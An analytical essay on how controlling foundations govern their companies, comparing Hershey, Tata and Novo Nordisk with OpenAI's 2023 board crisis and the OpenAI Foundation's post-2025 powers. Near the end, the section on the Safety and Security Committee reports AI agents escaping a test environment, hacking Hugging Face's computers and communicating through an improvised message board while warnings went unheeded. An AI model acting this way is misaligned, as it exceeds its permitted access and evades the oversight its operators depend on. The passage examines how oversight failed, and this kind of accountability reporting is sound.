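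Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. If they are right, the school's share of the loss was more than $800 million, although the attorney general's job was to protect the charity. Hansmann and Thomsen object that this is a single event, and that Hershey's shares strongly outperformed the market over the four years around it. This doesn't settle the matter, because a company can do well and still be worth more to a buyer. But part of the extra value probably came from savings a competitor expected from merging the two businesses, and some of those savings could have come from the plant closures the town feared.

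### Tata, 2016 to 2021

Charitable trusts set up by the Tata family own about two-thirds of Tata Sons, the holding company of one of India's largest business groups. Cyrus Mistry, whose family's companies owned about 18% of Tata Sons, became its executive chairman in 2012. His predecessor, Ratan Tata, still chaired the main trusts, and the two men came to disagree about strategy and about how much the company should tell the trusts.

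On 24 October 2016 the board of Tata Sons removed Mistry at a meeting whose agenda had not mentioned his dismissal. Ratan Tata, then 78, took over as interim chairman the same day. In early 2017 the board gave the job to Natarajan Chandrasekaran, who ran the group's most valuable company, Tata Consultancy Services.

Mistry was still chairman of several operating companies, each with its own board and outside shareholders, and he used these positions to resist. The independent directors of Indian Hotels and Tata Chemicals publicly supported him, and Tata Sons owned well under half of each company, so it couldn't be sure of winning a shareholder vote at either. But it owned 73% of Tata Consultancy Services, and replaced him as chairman there within three weeks.

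A trust that controls a holding company therefore has less power over the businesses below it than its majority in the holding company suggests. But Tata Sons also owned the Tata name, which the operating companies used under licence, so a board that defied it for long would have taken a serious risk. Tata Sons called shareholder meetings to remove Mistry from the operating companies' boards. He lost the vote at Tata Consultancy Services on 13 December and resigned from the other boards six days later.

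Cyrus Mistry's family companies went to court, complaining that Tata Sons had oppressed its minority shareholders. They lost at first, but in December 2019 an appeal tribunal held that the October 2016 board meeting had been illegal, as The Indian Lawyer's *Supreme Court Sets Aside NCLAT Order of Reinstatement of Mr. Cyrus Mistry* (2021) explains. The tribunal ordered Mistry's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended that order within weeks and overturned it in March 2021.

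The judges had a practical reason as well as legal ones for not reinstating Mistry. LiveLaw (2021) reported their view that courts don't enforce contracts for personal services and that reinstatement was "too big a pill even for the complainant companies" to swallow. Mistry had already said he no longer wanted the job. He also had nothing comparable to the contract that gave Ted Gill control of Unknown Worlds, which the Delaware judge relied on to reinstate Gill.

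*Tata Vs Mistry* (Ramachandran and Ramesh, 2022) argued that the court should reconsider what it had said about the role of a company's directors, but the court declined to reopen the case that May. By then the trusts' choice of chairman had been running the group for more than five years. Slow courts helped the trusts because their chairman was already in office, just as they had helped Allen Wu while he remained in office at Arm China.

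### Novo Nordisk, 2025 to 2026

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls about 77% of the votes in the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk but owns just over a quarter of its shares. By 2025 the company was losing ground to Eli Lilly in the American market for weight-loss drugs, and its share price had fallen by more than half in a year.

The foundation acted in stages. When Novo Nordisk announced in May that it would replace its chief executive, the foundation's chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, began attending board meetings as an observer. He had run the company from 2000 to 2016. Mike Doustdar, who had led its international business, became chief executive in August and announced 9,000 job cuts the next month.

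Sørensen then pressed for changes to the board, which he thought had been too slow to recognise what was happening in America. The directors proposed adding a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted a much bigger change. In a statement quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), the board cited the foundation's "control of the majority of votes" among its reasons for calling a shareholder meeting to elect new members.

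That meeting took place on 14 November, only 24 days after the public announcement. Helge Lund stepped down as chair, along with the vice chair and five independent directors, and Sørensen replaced him (Novo Nordisk, 2025).

Some investors disliked the change. One market participant told Fortune (2025) that he couldn't recall such a large shake-up all at once in nearly 20 years. Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote* (2025) reports that Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained and that CalSTRS, the California teachers' pension fund, voted against the new directors. The foundation had enough votes to win without them. One candidate, Mikael Dolsten, withdrew shortly before the meeting, and the foundation left the new board to find more members for the annual meeting in March 2026.

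Sørensen now chaired both the foundation and the company, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to keep some distance between them. Hansmann and Thomsen's measure would miss this, because it counts shared directors regardless of whether one of them chairs both boards. Sørensen seemed to recognise the problem. He planned to stay for two or three years and told investors that the foundation did not want to keep running things this way, according to BioSpace. He also gave up the chair of Novo Holdings, which manages the foundation's investments, to Lars Green.

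Replacing the directors took much less time than reviving the business. In February 2026 Novo Nordisk forecast that its sales would fall that year. In November its finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, was leaving, and B.T.'s *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* (2026) reported that he would run the Lundbeck Foundation from January.

### Why the Hershey trustees failed

| | Hershey | Tata | Novo Nordisk |
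|---|---|---|---|
| What the foundation wanted | To sell the company | To replace the holding company's chairman | To replace most of the directors |
| Who was ready to take over | A buyer, Wrigley | The previous chairman | A former chief executive |
| Who objected | Workers, the town and former pupils | The dismissed chairman, his family's companies and some independent directors | Some investors |
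| Who could stop it | The attorney general, through a court | Company tribunals and courts | Probably nobody |

The Hershey trustees had about as large a share of the votes as the Novo Nordisk Foundation, so voting power can't explain the different outcomes. The trustees' aim seems more important. They were trying to sell the shares, which were the charity's main property, and an attorney general supervises that kind of decision. Replacing directors is normally left to the shareholder, and when the same trust replaced most of the Hershey company's directors in November 2007, no attorney general stopped it.

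A foundation can't rely on this distinction completely. If trustees dismissed a popular chief executive and the company then lost half its value, an attorney general could reasonably ask whether they had been careless with the charity's money. Anger among thousands of local voters would make that question more likely. The Hershey sale threatened a town's main employer two months before an election in which Fisher was a candidate. The disputes at Tata and Novo Nordisk, by contrast, were about who would sit on the board.

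Tata and Novo Nordisk also benefited from having experienced people ready to step in. Ratan Tata and Sørensen had run the business for many years, so banks, customers and senior managers already knew them. A foundation whose trustees are all scientists or charity workers would have to look outside for a leader while the company was in turmoil. Danish foundations can draw on one another's executives, as Knudsen's move to the Lundbeck Foundation suggests. A foundation that owns the only company of its kind in the country has fewer people to choose from.

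Most staff at Tata and Novo Nordisk kept the same boss. The chief executives of Tata's main operating companies stayed when Mistry went, and Doustdar ran Novo Nordisk before and after the board changed. Novo Nordisk's four employee-elected directors also kept their seats. Staff there had more reason to protest about the job cuts than about the change of directors, and Doustdar had announced the cuts before the old board left.

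None of these foundations faced employees who could move together to a rival and take most of the business with them. If many employees had resigned, Novo Nordisk would still have had its patents and factories, Tata its steelworks, and Hershey its chocolate brands.

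## OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board could choose who ran its company, much as the Novo Nordisk Foundation could. But most of the company's value lay in its roughly 770 employees, whom rivals were eager to hire. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were to leave the board.

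Much of the evidence about those five days emerged years later, through a lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. The case made private messages and sworn testimony public before a judge dismissed his claims in May 2026, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. This evidence needs some care because Musk's side selected the documents to support its case, as GeekWire noted after going through more than 200 of them. The witnesses also had their own interests. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified in October 2025 and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

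### The board, Microsoft and the staff before the vote

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, and capped their returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary.

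By November 2023 that board had six members, down from a larger number at the start of the year. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three worked elsewhere and held no shares in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

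Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had invested $13 billion in three deals, the last for $10 billion in January 2023. It had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI itself could still sell the technology, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). Microsoft also supplied the supercomputers, and OpenAI's finance chief later recalled that the company then "relied on a single compute provider".

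Microsoft also had some formal power. The 2019 agreement required OpenAI to get Microsoft's approval for "Major Decisions", including a merger, a dissolution or a change in the company's structure. According to GeekWire, a Microsoft executive testified that Microsoft had never refused such a request. Nobody seems to have thought that OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to dismiss its chief executive.

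Employees were waiting to sell some of their shares to investors in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Suppose an employee planned to sell $3 million of shares, and thought the sale was 90% likely to go ahead under Altman but only 30% likely without him. His dismissal would have reduced her expected proceeds by $1.8 million, whatever she thought of the board's reasons. In Barnard's terms, this put the dismissal well outside her zone of indifference.

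### The case against Altman

Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the board that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, Altman would "find a way to make them disappear". Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

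The outside directors also had complaints. McCauley testified that Altman resisted oversight and that the board doubted what he told it (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). Toner and McCauley learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. She later claimed that Altman had then lied to other directors to push her off the board (Fortune (2024)). Sutskever thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported asking her to leave.

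Altman called the accusations "misunderstandings" when he testified in 2026, and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

The board did little to check the memo's claims. Sutskever had named several colleagues the directors might want to speak to, but he knew of no such conversations. He hadn't spoken to them himself because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". One of his accusations concerned whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go through OpenAI's internal safety board. He admitted in 2025 that he had known about this only second-hand, and that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board.

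### Friday: a lawful dismissal

Hayden Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that on Thursday 16 November Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They told Murati that night. On Friday she phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

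The board published its announcement at noon, California time. The only reason it gave was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the board to do its job. It gave no examples. The board also expected Brockman to stay on as president after losing his board seat, and looked forward to a "seamless transition" (OpenAI (2023)).

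Brockman resigned within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a few other researchers. Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman that they would resign too. McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard that the two men were phoning staff and calling the dismissal an "evil coup".

Accounts differ on whether Altman fought his dismissal from the start. He has claimed that he was going to accept it until other people resisted. Zvi notes in *OpenAI #16* that this differs from the account in a long investigation by the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

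Microsoft's first public response favoured the board's choice of successor. The company told the Associated Press that afternoon that it remained "committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023).

### The weekend: Murati and Microsoft change sides

On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By the evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., where Altman could continue his work. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated it would cost about $25 billion to hire OpenAI's staff and match their pay and unvested shares. That is about $32 million per employee and nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

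Meanwhile, the directors were losing the argument inside the company. At a meeting, executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destruction would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought the answer that weekend was "definitely" no.

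The board also considered a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, did not know which side had approached the other first. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive" than he was, and Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended very quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which he could not describe.

Murati, whom the board had put in charge, soon pressed the directors to rehire Altman and Brockman in different roles, Fortune (2023) reported. On Sunday the board issued a statement standing by its decision, and Murati told Nadella she would not sign it. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.

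Witnesses disagree about why the board replaced Murati as interim chief executive. In their letter, staff treated the replacement as another blunder. Toner testified that Murati had refused to stay in the role unless the board could "legitimize" its decision to remove Altman, although Murati's own complaints had helped to cause it. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati responded that the board had not followed a trustworthy process or been open about its reasons (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026). She had criticised how Altman managed people but wanted him to remain chief executive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

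The board's intentions are also unclear. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 texts between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In one, she told him the directors were convinced he had to go. He asked why they had spent all weekend saying they wanted him back, and she answered only that they wanted a new chief executive in place that night. Both accounts could be true if D'Angelo was negotiating while the other directors had doubts, as some of the texts suggest.

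Shear didn't firmly support the board either. He threatened to resign unless it gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Late on Sunday Nadella publicly offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and members of their team.

### Monday and Tuesday: the letter and the deal

South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that by the end of Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter to the board. The signatories, with Murati listed first, wrote that the board's handling of the dismissal had put OpenAI's work at risk. They warned that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had promised jobs for everyone. They would do this "imminently" unless the directors met their demands, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*.

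The letter, together with Altman's leadership and Microsoft's offer, made it much easier for staff to leave as a group. If they believed that Microsoft would also replace their shares, then in the earlier coordination model each employee would leave once she expected 20% of her colleagues to go. Nobody can now tell how many would have left. To join Microsoft, staff would have had to give up shares they were about to sell and rely on a promise, so most probably preferred to have Altman back at OpenAI.

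Sutskever signed the letter too. When a lawyer asked him in 2026 why he had changed sides, he said he had feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". His switch didn't give Altman a majority on the board, because Altman and Brockman were no longer directors. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the four votes and could have refused the letter's demands indefinitely.

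On Tuesday the directors negotiated over who would replace them. Altman, who was no longer a director or an employee, sent possible names to Microsoft's executives. Nadella rejected one candidate, and Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reported that Nadella testified he objected to people with ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also stressed that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored him.

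That evening Altman proposed a three-person board of former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Microsoft's president thought Summers "too risky", but Altman was willing to accept him and asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with it". OpenAI announced the deal that night.

### Who had each kind of support

| Support | Who had it at noon on Friday | When it moved |
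|---|---|---|
| Legal authority over the chief executive | The board | It didn't; the directors themselves voted to reinstate Altman |
| The acting chief executive | The board | By Sunday, when Murati was working for Altman's return |
| Staff | Neither side clearly | From Friday evening, and overwhelmingly by Monday |
| Computers | Microsoft | They stayed with Microsoft, which offered Altman's team a home on Sunday |
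| Models and code | OpenAI, with a licence to Microsoft | Ownership didn't move, but the licence made Microsoft a plausible place to continue |
| Microsoft's public backing | Murati, as the board's choice | Privately by Saturday, and publicly on Sunday night |

No court overturned the board's dismissal of Sam Altman. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the board had "acted within its broad discretion". Nobody was disputing the directors' right to dismiss him, so faster courts would not have helped them.

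Toner told the Wall Street Journal that one of OpenAI's lawyers had warned her she would breach her duties as a director if she didn't resign at once, because Altman's dismissal might bring the company down (Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). She called this an "intimidation tactic". The warning would be more convincing at an ordinary company. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, explained that a nonprofit's directors owe loyalty to its mission and may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing it.

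### What the directors won

The directors got better terms than the letter had offered them:

| Demand in the letter | What happened |
|---|---|
| Every director resigns | Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, but D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new lead directors, such as Taylor and the former director Will Hurd | Taylor became chairman, and Summers joined |
| Altman and Brockman return | They got their jobs back, but not their board seats |

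The departing directors also insisted on an outside investigation, according to *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. These were real concessions, since the three-person board that would choose all future directors included a man who had voted to dismiss Altman and at first didn't include Altman.

The WilmerHale investigation and Altman's removal from the board turned out to matter less than they had seemed to. WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, but OpenAI released only a short summary of the findings. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that her biggest worry about the episode was that the public had not learned what really happened. On the day OpenAI announced the results, less than four months after Altman's dismissal, it returned him to the board and added three new directors. Nadella had suggested one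 of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, in the November texts.

The directors lost their seats, and their decision was reversed. The board also lost much of its experience in AI safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors' lack of such experience worried her. Nadella had mostly proposed business leaders because, he said in court, he "didn't think the challenge was safety".

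Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's billions can't buy a voting seat on new OpenAI board*. It had probably gained more on the Tuesday, when Altman asked its executives whom they would accept.

### Whether any board could have won

One explanation is that the board could never have kept its power once staff and Microsoft sided against it. Microsoft had the money and the computers, and its licence let it keep using OpenAI's technology. Nadella boasted at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Zilis remembered the remark as "terrifying" because she took it to mean that Microsoft had complete control.

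Toner's testimony is the best evidence for this view. She said Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and "changed the calculus" about how to serve the mission (Luciano-Adams 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Nadella denies demanding that the board reinstate Altman, and says the offer was meant to keep staff from leaving for competitors. Even if that was his only motive, the offer had the same effect on the board.

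But Microsoft had backed Murati at the start of the weekend. Nadella wanted OpenAI's work to continue without interruption, and Altman's return was one way to achieve that. If Murati had calmly taken charge on Friday afternoon with Sutskever beside her, and no senior researcher had resigned, Microsoft would have had much less reason to prepare a subsidiary on Saturday. Murati and Sutskever had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, so the board could reasonably hope for their public support, but it had apparently not made sure that it would get it.

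The pending share sale was a harder problem to avoid. If the board had waited until the sale was complete, employees would already have had their money, but by then Altman might have removed Toner and appointed more allies. The board's structure gave it few good moments to act and little room for mistakes.

### The board's mistakes

Sutskever testified that the board's process for removing Altman was "rushed" because the directors were inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". WilmerHale found that the board had not foreseen that its decision would destabilise the company, and that it had acted quickly, without warning important partners, investigating fully or letting Altman respond.

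OpenAI's directors gave their interim chief executive less than a day's notice, whereas Market Basket's directors had prepared for months before they suspended Arthur T. Demoulas and his closest allies in 2025. OpenAI's directors also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to keep working for the company.

OpenAI's board also had no one who could do the work if the staff left. TCW had secured replacements by buying a rival firm before it dismissed Jeffrey Gundlach. The closest OpenAI's board came was a possible merger with Anthropic, but the two sides discussed it only after Sam Altman's dismissal, and it would have needed Microsoft's approval as a "Major Decision".

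The directors had a decent reason for secrecy before the vote. If Altman had learned of the plan, he could have rallied staff and investors before the board acted. The judge in the Market Basket case accepted much the same reason for not warning a chief executive. The directors' silence afterwards is harder to defend. Employees, Microsoft and even the new chief executive were asking what Altman had done. The directors had 52 pages of allegations, but on Sunday they added only that his "lack of transparency" had undermined their supervision of the company.

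The directors may have kept quiet partly to protect Murati, whose private messages filled the memo and who had not told her staff about her part in the dismissal. Publishing the memo might also have convinced employees that the case was weak, since much of it was secondhand. The board would have been in a better position to publish the allegations if it had checked them first.

Better preparation would probably have prevented some of the early resignations and given the board a few more days. It is much less certain that it would have kept most of the staff, because a persuasive account of Altman's behaviour would not have replaced the money they expected from the share sale.

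### Letting the company fail

The three remaining directors could also have refused to give in. They had the votes, and OpenAI would still have owned its models, its code and the ChatGPT name even if nearly everyone had left. Murati told Altman that the directors didn't "care if everyone quits". In December, Toner still argued that OpenAI's destruction might fit its mission, although she also said the dismissal was meant to strengthen the company.

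The earlier example of a foundation that thinks its chief executive's policy is harmful gives this position some support. About 91% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter. If the same share of the value leaves and continues the policy elsewhere, that foundation scores the result at about −14, which is better than the −20 it gets by giving way.

Those numbers depend on the directors believing that OpenAI did harm under Altman. Toner said that the decision was about trust and that the board didn't want to slow OpenAI's work. WilmerHale also found that the decision didn't arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, although Sutskever's memo accused Altman of creating an environment unsuited to building AGI safely. Suppose the directors valued OpenAI under Altman at 40 to the mission, because a nonprofit board could still restrain him, and the same team inside Microsoft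 at −20. Holding on would still score −14, but giving way would score 40.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff could have changed the effect of OpenAI's collapse. If the staff had scattered, the collapse might at least have slowed the race to build AGI. If they had all moved to Microsoft, they would have continued the same research for a company that had no duty to put humanity's interests ahead of its shareholders'. The nonprofit would have kept its models and principles but could have done little with them.

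This argument assumes that most of the signatories meant what they had signed. If only a third of them had left, the directors would have kept a damaged but working laboratory and shown future chief executives that they were willing to use their power. But customers could have left while the directors waited to see how many staff would go, and a state attorney general might have asked why the directors of a charity had let its main asset lose most of its value.

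### Whether Altman deserved to go

Many people think the outcome was right because the board should not have dismissed Altman. WilmerHale found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and OpenAI's new board unanimously concluded that he and Brockman were the right leaders. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism, a movement in which some people worry a great deal about AI. He thought the directors could have set back "the tremendous benefits of artificial intelligence". Nadella called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and suspected that jealousy had played a part.

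Sutskever's admissions are the strongest support for this side. He had relied on Murati for his most serious examples, and she wanted Altman to stay. The board might well have struggled to prove the memo's allegations in court on the day it voted. On this view, the staff corrected a serious mistake that nobody else could, because the directors answered to no shareholders.

WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct didn't require removal leaves open whether it justified removal. The firm also found that the board's public statement had accurately described the board's reasons. The directors who oversaw the review had joined under the deal that brought Altman back, although Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Murati, who had wanted Altman to return, testified that he continued to tell people what they wanted to hear after he came back. Several others who had worked closely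 with him had reached similar conclusions about his honesty.

The letter is weaker evidence about Altman's conduct than it seems from the number of signatures. Most employees had not seen the memo, so they were judging a dismissal that directors they hardly knew had not explained, a few weeks before they expected to sell their shares. They had good reasons to object to the dismissal even if every allegation was true.

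## The OpenAI Foundation's powers since 2025

In December 2024, a year after Sam Altman's return, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that funded charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Fried and Reiter think investors were part of the reason, because SoftBank had made new funding conditional on the business becoming a conventional company without capped returns.

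The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, resisted the plan. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and on 28 October it completed a restructuring on terms the two attorneys general had negotiated. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a *public benefit corporation*, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

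### Class N shares

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held an ordinary stake of 26% in the Group, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

The Foundation controls the Group through a separate class of shares, Class N, which only it holds. These shares let it appoint every director of the Group and replace them at any time, so it could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board. New investors can dilute that stake without reducing the Foundation's control, which foundations usually risk losing when their companies need a lot of outside money.

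Other shareholders can also remove directors, although two published readings of the charter differ on the vote required. Fried and Reiter read it as requiring two-thirds of the votes that the Foundation doesn't hold. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, describes a two-thirds vote of all shareholders. If each ordinary share has one vote and the stakes are still those of October 2025, the first reading requires about 49% of all shares and the second about 67%. Employees and investors other than Microsoft hold 47%, so without the Foundation's votes they would need Microsoft's support under either reading.

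Shareholders can remove at most a third of the directors in any 12 months, and the Foundation appoints the replacements. Fried and Reiter conclude that this power is weak. Not For Private Gain warns that shareholders could still remove the directors who care most about the mission, which seems possible if Microsoft agreed.

The Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, issue new shares that vote on directors. Similar approval rights would have helped some owners and guardians in the earlier cases. CBS's directors tried to dilute their controlling shareholder with new voting shares, and Unilever sold a business that the Ben & Jerry's directors were trying to restrict.

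The Foundation's directors can give up the Class N shares, much as Baylor's trustees voted to end the Baptist convention's control. The directors must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before they consent to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights. This notice gives him time to ask a court to stop the change, but the agreement doesn't let him veto it.

### What the attorneys general secured

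OpenAI accepted about 20 conditions. These matter most for control, according to the memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General (2025):

- On safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee, made up of Foundation directors, can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
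- The committee's chair can't be a director of the Group, but can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- The Group must give the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what that means, the Foundation's board decides.
- The Group must publish a report on its mission every year, and its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

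The committee's right to approve the Group's actions depends on a contract that OpenAI hasn't published, and outsiders can't tell how OpenAI defines "safety and security". Fried and Reiter think many AI projects are likely to raise safety or security issues, which could let the committee veto a wide range of the Group's decisions. A narrower definition might cover little more than the launch of new models.

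Under California's agreement, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She told reporters that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Members of the public generally can't enforce these conditions themselves. Elon Musk's lawsuit didn't change the structure, because a judge dismissed his claims in May 2026. Enforcement therefore depends largely on the two attorneys general, who are elected and whose successors may be less interested in OpenAI.

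### Nine shared directors

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the Group's board, including Altman and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". It does spare the Foundation one problem that owners can face in Aghion and Tirole's model, which is having nobody inside the company to tell them what is going on.

The overlap has changed only a little since the restructuring. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board alone, making him the second Foundation-only director alongside Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee.

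The attorneys general had required that, by late October, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. California's memorandum specifies a "current" Foundation director, which could mean that OpenAI had to move someone off the Group's board instead of adding a newcomer. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a very critical review from the first anniversary of the agreement, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement.

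EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, has campaigned for closer scrutiny of OpenAI's governance. The critics mainly object that the nine people who sit on both boards have to supervise themselves. They must put the mission first as Foundation directors, but usually have to weigh it against investors' returns as Group directors. Annual training on these duties, another of the conditions, seems a weak remedy. Hansmann and Thomsen found that Danish companies did best when they shared one or two directors with their foundations, far fewer than OpenAI's nine.

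Some directors also have business interests connected to OpenAI. Documents from Musk's case showed that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI, according to the *Report Card*. Nubank and BNY are OpenAI customers. These ties don't prove that any director has neglected the mission, but a director whose own company relies on OpenAI may find it harder to vote for a costly delay.

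### The committee's record

Kolter testified in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the Foundation's power works, although Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has revealed little about when or why the committee used it.

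A much harder test came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain lists several earlier warnings. In May a team at OpenAI noticed AI agents using an improvised message board to communicate, but didn't understand its significance. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed testing. OpenAI realised its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had made it public.

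Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew of these warnings. A power to halt releases wouldn't have helped by itself, because the attack happened during internal testing. The committee also has a wider right to approve safety-related actions, but it can't use this right on a decision it hasn't heard about. OpenAI has since assigned the committee to oversee its investigation.

California is also investigating OpenAI. The attorney general's office confirmed this in reply to a public records request from the coalition, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, by Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026). In September the office announced that it was looking into the Hugging Face incident. These inquiries are some evidence that supervision didn't end when OpenAI signed the agreement.

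### $167 billion and a planned listing

The Foundation is now the largest American charity by estimated assets. A tax filing obtained by The New York Times valued its stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to Slashdot's summary, *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and in March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year.

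Nearly all this wealth depends on OpenAI. If a dispute cut the value of the Group by a fifth, the Foundation would lose about $28 billion on its shares, or nearly 700 times what it gave away in 2025. Its directors wouldn't personally lose this money, but any who think the Foundation does most of its good through grants would have a reason to avoid the dispute. Not For Private Gain similarly argues that the right to extra shares rewards the Foundation for very fast growth even when caution might serve the public better.

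OpenAI is considering a stock market listing as soon as 2027. Class N shares could remain in place after the listing, and the coalition has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to delay the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI discloses the risks of this arrangement to investors.

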